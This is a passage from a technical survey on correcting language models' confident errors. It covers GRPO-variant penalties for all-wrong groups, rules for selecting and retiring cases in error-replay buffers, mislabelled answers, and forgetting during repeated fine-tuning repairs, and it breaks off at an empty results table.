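*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an exact formula for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the G rollouts are right, the update is

s × (average gradient of the right rollouts − average gradient of the wrong ones), with s = √(k(G − k)) ÷ G

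Here, each rollout's gradient is the gradient of its log-probability, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight rollouts, s is 0.5 if four are right, 0.33 if one is right, and 0 if none are right.

Under this formula, if one GRPO rollout answers "Canberra" and seven answer "Sydney", the update pushes "Canberra" by +0.33 and "Sydney" by −0.33, however confident the model was. The probabilities cancel, as they do in DPO. For short answers like these, confidence therefore matters mainly because it makes right answers rare. Eight rollouts contain no right answer 78% of the time in the confident case and 3% of the time in the hesitant case. Averaged over many groups, s is about 0.07 for the confident error and 0.44 for the hesitant one.

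All-wrong groups are common. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with 16 rollouts per question. Nearly 45% of the groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems with all-wrong groups, though a weaker model would naturally fail more problems on every attempt. Some of these groups come from confident errors and others from problems on which the model gives a different wrong answer each time, but GRPO treats both kinds the same way.

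### A virtual success

Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, add one imaginary rollout with the maximum reward to every group. No response goes with it. Its reward simply enters the average and the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − average of the G rewards and 1) ÷ standard deviation of the same G + 1 numbers

If all G rollouts fail, the average reward is 1/(G + 1) and the standard deviation is √G/(G + 1), so each failure gets an advantage of −1/√G. For eight rollouts, that is −0.35. In a mixed group with one right answer in eight, the right answer's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.87, and each wrong answer's penalty grows from 0.38 to 0.53.

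The added penalties can destabilise training. Nan and colleagues saw a run collapse when they gave every wrong answer a fixed advantage of −1 and every right answer 0.1. To prevent this, NGRPO also caps updates more tightly for penalised rollouts than for rewarded ones.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and scored it by its success over 1 to 256 attempts per problem. Their method scored 31.3 on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 28.3 for GRPO, and 86.1 on AMC, an easier competition, compared with 81.0. Most of the gain came from the changes to mixed groups and the cap, since leaving out the all-wrong groups lowered the scores only to 30.5 and 84.4.

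NGRPO gives all-wrong groups a nonzero advantage, but every wrong rollout in a group gets the same advantage, regardless of the model's confidence in it. The push is still multiplied by 1 − p, so in an all-wrong group the push on a sampled "Sydney" is 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02 in the confident case, compared with 0.19 in the hesitant one.

### A penalty that grows with confidence

Feng and colleagues' method, LENS, makes the penalty depend on confidence. They start by treating the model as a predictor of whether an answer is right, and ask which update would make its predictions fit the observed results best. Right answers keep a reward of 1, while a wrong answer gets

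reward = −p ÷ (D − p)

where D is 1 divided by the number of right answers to the question. Australia has one capital, so D is 1, and "Sydney" gets −19 in the confident case and −0.82 in the hesitant one. Multiplying by 1 − p gives pushes of −0.95 and −0.45, which are exactly the pushes on "Sydney" in supervised fine-tuning. In its ideal form, then, the penalty fully cancels the weakness of reinforcement learning on confident errors.

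The version they trained is much milder. It uses the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities as p. When every response in a group is wrong, they set D to twice the group's highest confidence, which keeps the ratio from exceeding 1. They then divide the result by the number of rollouts, subtract the group's average, and give these groups a quarter of the weight of groups with both right and wrong responses.

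Suppose eight rollouts all fail, four with a confidence of 0.9 and four with 0.6. D is 1.8, the ratios are 1 and 0.5, and dividing by eight gives rewards of −0.125 and −0.0625. After subtracting the average, the more confident failures have an advantage of −0.03 and the others +0.03, so training reinforces the less confident wrong answers. If all eight have the same confidence, every advantage is zero again. A model that answers "Sydney" eight times in the same words would also get no training signal from LENS. Long solutions vary more, so groups of them will usually provide some.

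Compared with GRPO, LENS raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 54.1% to 56.6% for the Llama model and from 67.1% to 68.6% for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by about two to three points. In a separate comparison using different training data, GRPO reached 56.9%, adding only the new rewards for all-wrong groups reached 58.1%, and the full method reached 58.6%. All-wrong groups accounted for a larger share of the gain than they did in NGRPO, although this comparison rests on a single training run.

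Both teams measured mathematical accuracy. Neither reported how many confident errors its method corrected, or whether the model lost abilities outside mathematics.

*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* also makes the penalty grow with confidence, but uses the confidence the model has gained since training began. It multiplies GRPO's advantage for a wrong rollout by 1 + log(1 + e^c), where c is the average change in the log-probability of the rollout's tokens. An error that was already confident before training has a c near zero, so its factor is about 1.69, the same as for a hesitant error whose probability hasn't changed. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the advantage is zero and the factor has no effect. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised single-attempt accuracy from 73.4% to 74.2% and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 91.3%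 to 94.3%.

A developer who already knows the right answer can train on it directly. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains models to judge descriptions of emotion, adds the correct output to each group of samples that are all wrong and gives it a positive advantage. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds a supervised loss on correct solutions from a stronger model, which amounts to giving every token in them an advantage of 1. With either method, "Canberra" enters the update even if the model never samples it, and the push is larger when the model assigns it a lower probability.

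## How are cases chosen for the buffer, and when do they leave it?

A developer has to decide which of a model's errors to store. If all of them were replayed, the most common mistakes would take up most of the training, and some of the "errors" would be right answers that the answer key marks as wrong. Most methods choose cases by one of five rules.

- A confidence threshold, as in the repair loop above, favours mistakes the model makes in the same way nearly every time. Guo and colleagues' band of 0.2 to 0.9 is a variant with a ceiling.
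- Highest loss stores the examples whose recorded answer the model finds least probable. It favours obscure facts and unusual wording as well as real misconceptions.
- Failure rate stores the questions the model fails most often over repeated samples, whether or not its wrong answers agree. Safety researchers use the share of harmful responses in a similar way.
- Reducible loss subtracts the loss of a second model, which has not trained on the example, from the loss of the current one. It favours errors that the second model's training shows to be learnable.
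- A quota by type sorts the failures into groups, such as wrong dates and wrong sums, and reserves places for each group. It favours variety.

The six invented cases below show how much the rules differ. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, and each short answer counts as one token. The reference loss is the second model's loss on the recorded answer.

| Question | Model's answer | Confidence | Failures in 10 samples | Loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss | Type |
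|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | 0.92 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Capitals |
| Capital of Nigeria | Lagos | 0.86 | 9 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | Capitals |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | Astana | 0.97 | 10 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 | Capitals |
| Year a village church opened | 1874 | 0.06 | 10 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.2 | Dates |
| Year the Suez Canal opened | 1867 | 0.30 | 10 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 | Dates |
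| Word problem about two trains | 42 km | 0.45 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | Sums |

If the buffer has room for three cases, no two rules fill it in the same way.

| Rule | Cases stored |
|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.8 | Australia, Nigeria, Kazakhstan |
| Highest loss | Church, trains, Kazakhstan |
| Highest failure rate | Church, Suez Canal, Kazakhstan |
| Highest reducible loss | Suez Canal, Australia, Nigeria |
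| One per type, the most confident | Kazakhstan, Suez Canal, trains |

The model's answer in the Kazakhstan case is correct, but the answer key still gives the capital as Nur-Sultan, which was its name from 2019 to 2022, before it became Astana again. Every rule except reducible loss stores this case in the buffer.

Loss and failure rate give nearly the same ranking for one-word answers, since both depend only on the probability of the right word. They rank the train problem differently because loss depends on the exact wording of the worked solution in the answer key, while failure rate depends only on whether the final number is correct, which it is half the time.

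### Reducible loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, devised reducible loss to speed up ordinary training, and called the method RHO-LOSS. They wanted to find the example that, if the model trained on it next, would most lower the loss on a separate holdout set. Trying out every candidate would take far too long. Bayes' rule lets them turn the problem around and ask how much training on the holdout set would lower the loss on the candidate. With some simplification, this gives

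reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of a model trained only on the holdout set

The developer trains the second model once and records its loss on every training example. At each step, the method draws a large batch at random, computes the current model's loss on each example, and trains on the tenth of the batch with the highest reducible loss. An example the model has already learned scores low because its current loss is low. A mislabelled example scores low because both models assign its label a low probability, and an example unlike anything in the holdout set also scores low.

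The second model can be small and fairly poor. On a million clothing photographs from the web, many with wrong labels, Mindermann and colleagues used one with only 62% accuracy. The main model then reached 72% accuracy, compared with 70% when examples were selected at random and 65% when those with the highest loss were selected.

*No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested the method on language models, notes that it still requires extra computation to train the second model, run it over the whole training set, and choose each batch. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) avoids training a second model by estimating the scores from examples in the prompt. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) uses the same idea in reinforcement learning to choose which stored experiences to replay.

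Reducible loss can fail on isolated facts, because questions about other countries don't teach a model that Australia's capital is Canberra. The example in the table depends on the second model having already learned this. If it hadn't, its loss would be as high as the current model's, and the Sydney error would look like a wrong label. The rule probably works better for mistakes of method, such as failing to convert units, because other examples can teach the correction. It can also miss a wrong label that recurs. If the holdout set also lists Nur-Sultan as Kazakhstan's capital, the second model will learn the old name, and the case will look worth replaying.

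### Sorting failures by type

Quotas depend on a sensible list of failure types. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, had a language model write the list as failures came in. For each failure, it reads the task, the failing model's steps and the feedback, then assigns the failure to an existing type, revises that type or creates a new one. In one run, an agent asked to follow every classical artist with enough followers on Spotify missed one because it read only the first page of results. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. The language model filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search", although the tasks look quite different.

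The Forge system gives more of its budget to failure types with more recorded cases. It spends the budget on writing new cases of each type instead of replaying the stored ones, and uses the new cases to improve a prompt. Improving the prompt on the original data alone gave an average score of 64.2% over eight benchmarks. Adding new cases based on randomly chosen training examples lowered the average to 62.4%, while basing them on failure types raised it to 68.2%. Also varying each case in four planned ways brought it to 72.2%.

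This is good evidence for letting failures decide what data to add, though the failures were not limited to confident ones. It is weaker evidence for quotas, because Yuan and Qian did not compare ways of dividing the budget. The team also used the new cases to update weights, and adding them to the GRPO training data raised scores on three benchmarks by 4 to 8 points with the same number of training steps.

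### Why confident errors attract wrong labels

Suppose a developer runs a model on 10,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 400 of them. The model gives the right answer with high confidence on 70% of those 400. A script that checks answers against the key marks these 280 answers wrong and adds them to the buffer. On the other 9,600 questions, the model is confidently wrong 3% of the time, which adds 288 real errors. About half the cases in the buffer are then correct answers marked wrong, although only 4% of the answers in the key were wrong.

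In general,

bad share of the buffer = m × r ÷ (m × r + (1 − m) × w)

where m is the share of labels that are wrong, r is how often the model is confidently right on those questions, and w is how often it is confidently wrong on the others. A capable model has a high r and a low w, so the confidence threshold lets through most of the wrong labels and few real errors.

A buffer of all errors would contain a much smaller share of false ones. If the model gets a quarter of the 9,600 well-labelled questions wrong, the buffer holds 2,400 real errors and at most 400 false ones, so at most about 14% are false. A confident-error buffer gets worse as the model improves. With r at 80% and w at 1%, it would hold 320 false errors and 96 real ones, so more than three quarters would be false.

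These cases also do more damage than their number suggests, because fine-tuning pushes a model that confidently answers "Astana" especially hard towards "Nur-Sultan".

Choosing training examples by their loss can favour mislabelled ones, a problem computer vision researchers found before it became pressing for language models. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced some of the labels with random ones. One method they used, Selective Backprop, compares each example's loss with recent losses and trains more often on those near the top. With clean labels, a version that trained on a third of the examples had a final error rate of 4.4%, against 4.3% for standard training, and reached a good error rate with a third of the work. With half the labels randomised, its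 error rate was 33.7%, against 13.3% for standard training. A milder version, which trained on half the examples, reached 14.7%. The team tracked which examples the method chose and confirmed that it oversampled the corrupted ones.

Hu and colleagues then selected cases by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. This helped considerably with random labels, but not with images they had replaced with noise. Entropy is no use for a buffer of confident errors because it is low whenever the model is confident, so the rule would skip the real errors along with the false ones.

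Mindermann and colleagues compared final accuracy under three of the selection rules. In the noisy versions, they changed labels at random with 10% probability. The last two rows are language tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether sentences are grammatical.

| Training data | Highest loss | Random selection | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90% | 87% | 91% |
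| CIFAR-10, noisy | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), clean | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Grammar | 78% | 76% | 80% |

Selecting the examples with the highest loss can therefore go from slightly better than random selection to useless when a tenth of the labels are wrong. *Bad Students Make Great Teachers* (2023) found a milder version of this on a much larger image collection. Training on high-loss examples barely beat random selection, while rules that used a second model's loss sped up training by 33%. All these studies selected by loss instead of confidence, but a confidence threshold has the same weakness because a confident answer that contradicts its label always has a high loss.

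When a model is strong, most of its apparent failures can be errors in the benchmark or the grading. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions on which an evaluator had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as wrong. Of 98 such questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, 86 had a faulty question or reference answer. In four more, the evaluator had rejected a correct response, and the model was wrong in the other eight. In three other sets, taken from public exercises and examinations, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. Errors by automatic checkers caused most of the cases in two of those sets. One checker rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity.

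Expert review beforehand doesn't remove the risk of selecting flawed tasks. Three experts checked each of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers later reviewed the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If the remaining tasks are sound, flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole set, so selecting by failure raised their share nearly fourfold. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

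*TheoPhysEval* (2026) reports a similar experience with newly written physics problems. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several of them, but the mistake was in the expert's solution in all but one case.

These audits selected questions that models repeatedly got wrong, and none measured confidence. Expert-level questions are also unusually hard to write and check, so a buffer of trivia questions may well have fewer wrong labels. Even so, when a strong model consistently fails a question, it is risky to assume that the label is right.

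### Rechecking the labels

Checking the buffer takes less work than checking the original dataset. In the example above, a person would check 568 cases instead of 10,000. If they catch 90% of the wrong labels and mistakenly discard 5% of the model's real errors, 28 mislabeled cases and about 274 real errors remain, and the mislabeled share falls from 49% to 9%.

The physicists who worked with Ansari and colleagues each reviewed questions from their own subfield. They first checked whether the question was well posed and the reference answer correct, and judged the model's response only if both were. This order helps separate bad labels from bad checkers, which need different remedies. A wrong reference answer needs correcting, an ambiguous question needs rewriting or removing, and a faulty checker may have misjudged many other responses. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each coding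 task independently, and another team confirmed any flaw they reported.

That much work is probably unnecessary for simple facts, which a developer can look up in a source independent of both the model and the answer key. Asking a second language model takes less effort but is less reliable, because models tend to share confident errors, as Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests. Still, if two models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a good reason to check the case first, and a high reference loss can be another.

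In Forge, a separate agent checks cases before they enter the training data. Using the same search tools as the agent that wrote the case, it checks whether the answer is valid and whether the case tests for the intended type of failure. On four benchmarks for which Yuan and Qian published the counts, between 73% and 98% of the proposed cases passed.

### When cases leave

The simplest removal rule is first in, first out, where each new case replaces the oldest once the buffer is full. This limits how long the model trains on a wrong label, but a burst of similar new failures can push out a rare error that the model still makes.

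In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model that handles images and text to discuss which of two responses a person preferred. A case enters the buffer, which is a queue, if either copy's final judgement is wrong or invalid. Training takes cases from the front of the queue and runs them again with the current models. Cases that now pass leave the buffer, and the others go to the back of the queue.

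The buffer held failures of any confidence, and replayed cases made up about a fifth of each batch. Between 21% and 35% of them passed, and the rate rose during training. Without replay, one copy of the model judged preferences less accurately, and the other improved less in the quality of its own responses. The version without replay saw each case only once, so extra training might explain part of the difference.

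A single success is weak evidence of a repair. If a question leaves the buffer after one correct answer, a question the model gets right 30% of the time has a 30% chance of leaving on a single test. Requiring three successes in a row lowers that chance to less than 3%, while a question the model now gets right 95% of the time still has an 86% chance of passing. Rewording the question each time would also help catch overfitting to the buffer.

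Removing cases after success tends to raise the share of wrong labels in the buffer. Real errors leave as the model learns, but false errors, where a wrong label marks a right answer as a failure, tend to stay because the model keeps giving the right answer. Suppose each round of training clears 60% of the real errors in the earlier example but only 20% of the false ones. After two rounds, about 46 real errors and 179 false ones are left, so the false share has grown from 49% to 80%. The false errors that did leave are worse, because the model has learned the wrong answer to them. Zou and colleagues' queue doesn't limit how many times a case can fail, so a preference that a person recorded wrongly could circulate until training ends.

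Removing cases after repeated failure clears out mislabelled questions, but it also removes some real errors. With a limit of five failures in a row, a question whose wrong label the model matches 1% of the time has a 95% chance of being removed after its first five attempts, while a real error that the model gets right 30% of the time has a 17% chance. It therefore makes sense to have a person check these cases instead of deleting them. The best limit also depends on the kind of replay, since a case that keeps failing when replayed in a prompt may still be fixed by fine-tuning.

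Rescoring addresses a different problem, which is that stored scores go out of date as the model changes. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, keep a score for each stored example and blend in a new measurement whenever they replay it. Examples they don't replay keep their old scores, because recalculating everything would take more compute. When their memory is full, it drops the example with the lowest value of

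score ÷ (1 + number of replays)

An example with a score of 0.8 after three replays has a value of 0.2, so it leaves before an unreplayed example with a score of 0.3. This is a more gradual form of removal after repeated failure, because an example that keeps failing loses value with each replay until a newer one takes its place.

A case should enter the buffer when the model is confidently wrong and stay there until the model answers correctly. Suppose the entry threshold is 0.8 and training lowers the model's confidence in the wrong answer "Sydney" from 0.92 to 0.55. If the developer applied the entry rule again when rescoring, the case would be dropped even though the model still gets it wrong.

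### Does the choice of rule matter?

The most thorough comparison on language models found little benefit in choosing hard examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on between 1% and 75% of a training set. They tried five measures of difficulty for selecting the examples. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, models trained on randomly selected examples were about as accurate as those trained on examples selected by difficulty, and often more accurate.

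Their explanation is coverage, meaning how closely a subset resembles the whole training set. They clustered the training examples by the model's internal representation of them, then compared each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the full data. Accuracy fell as the two distributions diverged, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Hard examples came disproportionately from a few clusters. Taking one random example from each cluster matched random selection on the three question sets.

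They then used 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied collection of instructions. The table gives scores on a reasoning test (BBH) and a programming test (HumanEval) after training on 1% or 25% of the examples.

| Selection rule | BBH, 1% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per cluster | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| Random | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
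| Highest average loss (perplexity) | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Lowest confidence in the right answer | 45.2 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| Most variable gradients | 45.7 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| All examples | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Pandia and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs, but the results for random subsets suggest how large the variation may be. Their programming score was 36.5 with 5% of the data, 31.1 with 10% and 36.4 with 15%. Adding data shouldn't lower the score by five points and then raise it again, so differences of that size may be noise, including the 2.7-point advantage of clusters over random selection. The highest-loss rule's collapse at 1% is much too large to dismiss in this way, and the rule still does worse on the programming test at 25%, though by a smaller margin.

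The study chose from complete training sets, in which most examples are not errors. Its "lowest confidence" rule also differs from a confident-error threshold, because it selects examples where the model gives the right answer a low probability, whether the model is confident in "Sydney" or spreads its probability over several guesses. Its comparison within clusters is more relevant to a failure buffer. Taking the hardest example in each cluster, by loss, was no better than taking a random one, and it was worse with small subsets. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found with bird photographs that random examples from the same group could replace the stored errors with little drop in performance.

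Pu and colleagues compared rules for choosing which stored examples to replay. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to turn descriptions into regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and stored ordinary training examples in a memory as they went. Hard replay chose the stored examples with the highest scores, content-based replay chose those most similar to the current batch, and uniform replay chose at random. Each figure is an average over five runs.

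| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No replay | 68.75 ± 4.92% |
| Current batch used twice | 81.24% |
| Hard replay | 83.41% |
| Content-based replay | 83.65 ± 1.48% |
| Uniform replay | 85.04 ± 0.54% |

Hard and content-based replay differ by 0.24 points, about a sixth of the standard deviation between content-based runs, so this difference gives no reason to prefer either. Uniform replay leads content-based replay by 1.4 points, but with only five runs that could also be chance. Replay of any kind made a far larger difference than the choice of examples. In a separate test, even the size of the memory hardly mattered, with accuracy of 84.2% with room for ten examples and 85.0% with room for ten thousand.

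"Hard" has an unusual meaning here too, because the score measures how badly the model's internal representation of a description matches that of the correct pattern. Pu and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. The memory also holds examples the model gets right, so the experiment cannot show whether confident errors should get priority over other errors.

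Until someone compares the selection rules on confident errors whose labels have been verified, a developer has little reason to replay only the most extreme cases. A reasonable default would be to check the labels, divide the buffer by type of error, and draw at random within each type. This takes little effort, keeps one common mistake from filling the buffer, and avoids the rule that did worst when labels were wrong or the sample was small.

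## Does retraining on stored errors fix them without forgetting?

Supervised retraining on stored errors usually fixes nearly all of them immediately, but later repairs undo some of the earlier ones and damage answers the model originally got right. Mixing old training examples into the repairs prevents much of this damage. Almost all the evidence covers errors regardless of the model's confidence in them, and the most detailed experiments used models far smaller than current ones.

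### A hundred rounds of repair

In a 2022 experiment, Lin and colleagues repeatedly repaired BART-base, a model of about 140 million parameters that they had trained to answer questions about short passages from a dataset called SQuAD. They gave it 100 batches of 64 questions. The first batch resembled the training data, but the share of familiar questions shrank by a tenth with each batch, and by about the fortieth none were left. The other questions came from different collections, including trivia and search queries. After each batch, the model trained on the questions it had just got wrong. With plain fine-tuning, these errors totalled about 3,000 over the 100 batches.

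The team called this task continual model refinement. They measured the error-fixing rate, which is the share of a batch's errors that the model answers correctly right after training on them. They also tracked accuracy on the original data, all questions from earlier batches, incoming questions, and held-out questions. The held-out questions were different from the repaired ones, not rewordings of them.

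Some of the methods they compared restrain the weights. The simplest adds a penalty for every change:

loss = loss on the errors + λ × the sum of (new weight − old weight)² over all weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each term in that sum by an estimate of how much the weight mattered for earlier data. Training can then change unimportant weights almost freely.

The other methods replay examples from a memory, which holds all the original training data and every error so far. Random replay draws from it blindly. Maximally interfered replay (MIR) looks for the examples that the next repair would damage most, using a trial update:

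1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the current errors.
2. Draw a random pool of examples from the memory, for instance 256.
3. Compute each example's loss under the original model and under the copy.
4. Score each example by how much its loss rose.
5. Discard the copy, then train the real model on the current errors together with the highest-scoring examples.

Lin and colleagues also tried a variant, MaxLoss, that scores examples by their loss after the trial update and ignores the loss before it. Suppose the current error is "Sydney" for Australia's capital, and the trial update makes the copy less likely to name a country's largest city as its capital. Its loss on "Cairo" for Egypt's capital might rise from 0.1 to 1.3, while its loss on a question about the year a village church opened rises from 6.2 to 6.3. MIR would replay the Egyptian question, and MaxLoss would replay the one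 about the church. Like other highest-loss rules, MaxLoss therefore favours obscure facts and wrong labels even when the repair hasn't affected them.

The table gives the error-fixing rate averaged over the stream and the other scores at the end of it, all in per cent.

| Method | Errors fixed at once | Original data | Earlier batches | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 80.3 | 36.1 | 31.3 |
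| Plain fine-tuning | 97.4 | 66.2 | 77.7 | 48.9 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 97.2 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 51.2 |
| EWC | 97.5 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 53.3 |
| Random replay | 96.7 | 78.1 | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| MIR (pool of 256) | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.4 | 51.3 |
| MaxLoss (pool of 1,024) | 96.6 | 80.7 | 91.0 | 50.8 |
| MIR with equal penalty | 96.2 | 79.5 | 90.0 | 52.7 |
| One retraining at the end | 95.6 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 56.2 |

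Every method immediately fixed more than 95% of the errors, so that rate hardly distinguishes them. Plain fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on its original data by 14 points, and that accuracy was still declining towards the end of the stream. Replay prevented nearly all of that loss. The weight penalties preserved accuracy fairly well on earlier batches but much less on the original data.

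Targeted replay's advantage over random replay is smaller than it looks in the table. With pools of 256 and 512 examples, MaxLoss kept accuracy on the original data at 77.5%, slightly below random replay. Both targeted methods still beat random replay on earlier batches by 1 to 5 points at every pool size. When the main source of questions changed at nearly every batch, or hardly ever, random replay scored slightly better overall than both.

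On held-out questions, MaxLoss scored 2.5 points below EWC. The gap may be noise, because changing only the pool size from 1,024 to 512 raised MaxLoss from 50.8% to 52.8%. It is therefore weak evidence that replay makes a repair generalise less well. Every repair method scored far above the unrepaired model's 31.3%.

The last row shows a reference run in which Lin and colleagues collected the original model's errors over the whole stream, mixed them with a sample of SQuAD, and retrained the original model once. This run had the best retention and the best held-out score. A developer who can wait may therefore do better to let errors accumulate and retrain the original model than to update an already patched model a hundred times.

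The experiment provides little evidence about confident errors in particular, because its memory mixed errors of any confidence with the whole original training set, and MaxLoss could select examples from either. Many developers also start from a model whose training data they don't have, so they would need a substitute for most of this memory.

### Predicting what a repair will break

MIR checks only a small random pool of old examples, so it can miss the few that a repair would damage. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to predict the damage across the whole set without running the language model on each example. They used instruction-trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters and 3,600 old examples from 36 tasks.

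It can be hard to predict which correct answers retraining will change to wrong ones. In one example, FLAN-T5 wrongly output "Media Release" for a question about research methods and was trained to output "Behavior study" instead. The training also changed its answer to an unrelated question, whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates, from the correct "duplicates" to "not duplicates".

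The logits show what happened. On the research question, the repair lowered the logit for "not" by 3.38 and the one for "duplicates" by 3.78. This didn't matter there, because both words had almost no chance of appearing. Roughly a tenth of the change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words were nearly tied:

| First word of the answer | Logit before the repair | Logit after the repair |
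|---|---|---|
| "duplicates" | −2.23 | −2.63 |
| "not" | −2.30 | −2.56 |

Jin and Ren first built a forecaster that estimates how much of a logit change will carry over from one example to another. It worked on BART0, the 400-million-parameter model, but poorly on FLAN-T5. A less interpretable forecaster did better on both. To train it, they repaired a set of errors one at a time and recorded which old answers each repair broke. The forecaster turns each example, with its answer, into a vector h and estimates

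probability of forgetting = σ( h(old example) · h(repaired error) + b )

where b reflects how often earlier repairs broke that old example. For a new error, the developer computes one new vector and compares it with the stored ones, which takes far less computation than running the repaired model on every old example.

The team then fixed errors one after another, replaying a few old examples every five or ten training steps. The replay trained the model to reproduce the original model's outputs on these examples, not the labeled answers. The table shows how far accuracy on the old examples had fallen after the last fix, as a percentage of the starting accuracy.

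| Examples replayed | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 780M, all weights | FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Random | 5.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Chosen by MIR | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Most often forgotten before | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Forecast to be forgotten | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Actually forgotten | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

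Forecasting removed most of the forgetting that remained under random replay, and did almost as well as replaying the examples that a repair had actually broken. MIR was barely better than random replay. Jin and Ren suspect that its small pools rarely contained the affected examples, since a single repair broke only 1% to 10% of the old answers. These scores probably overstate somewhat how well all the replay methods work, because the examples available for replay were also used to measure forgetting. Jin and Ren report the same trends on separate validation data.

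Replay did less to preserve the repairs. More than 95% of the errors were answered correctly immediately after repair, but by the end of the stream the FLAN-T5 models answered only 67% to 83% of them correctly without replay, and 74% to 83% with forecast replay. The replayed examples all came from the original training data, so replay didn't directly protect earlier repairs. Lin and colleagues' memory did include past errors, which is a good reason to keep replaying some repaired cases after they leave the failure buffer.

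### Forgetting in larger models

In a follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) moved to open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on whole new tasks instead of stored errors, so this work is about forgetting in general. For each task, they measured how much the model's loss rose on up to 140,000 examples from its original training data. They arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each new task and a column for each old example.

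The grid turned out to have a simple structure. The plainest approximation is

forgetting ≈ (a number for the new task) × (a number for the old example)

For the OLMo models, this alone accounted for more than half of the variation, and adding two more terms of the same form raised that to at least 69%. So the model tends to forget the same old examples, largely regardless of what it learns next. The pattern was more complex in newer and more capable model families.

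Jin and Ren found that similarity between the new task and an old example barely predicted forgetting. The correlation was less than 0.1 whether they compared texts, internal representations or gradients. A developer who protects only the questions that look like the repaired ones may therefore miss most of the forgetting, although such questions are still worth including to catch overcorrection.

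The structure lets a developer predict forgetting from few measurements. The developer fine-tunes the model on the new task once, measures the damage on 30 old examples, and estimates the damage to the others using results from earlier tasks, much as a film service predicts ratings from those of similar viewers. A second fine-tuning run then replays the old examples with the highest predicted damage more often. In most of the settings tested, this reduced forgetting on held-out training data significantly more than random replay did. Scores on separate downstream tests improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. This kind of replay may therefore preserve the model's fit to its old data without users noticing a difference.

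### Stored errors or ordinary examples?

None of these experiments shows whether training on the stored errors helped more than training on the same number of ordinary examples would have. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. The researchers work at Fastino Labs, which built the agent they describe. It retrains small models on their logged failures. One experiment used Qwen3-8B and school mathematics problems. Some logged questions contained typos or distracting numbers, and others were "poisoned" with changes such as false premises. Every example came with a correct answer, so wrong labels could not explain the differences in accuracy. The table gives percentage accuracy on 572 test questions.

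| Training data | All questions | Noisy questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
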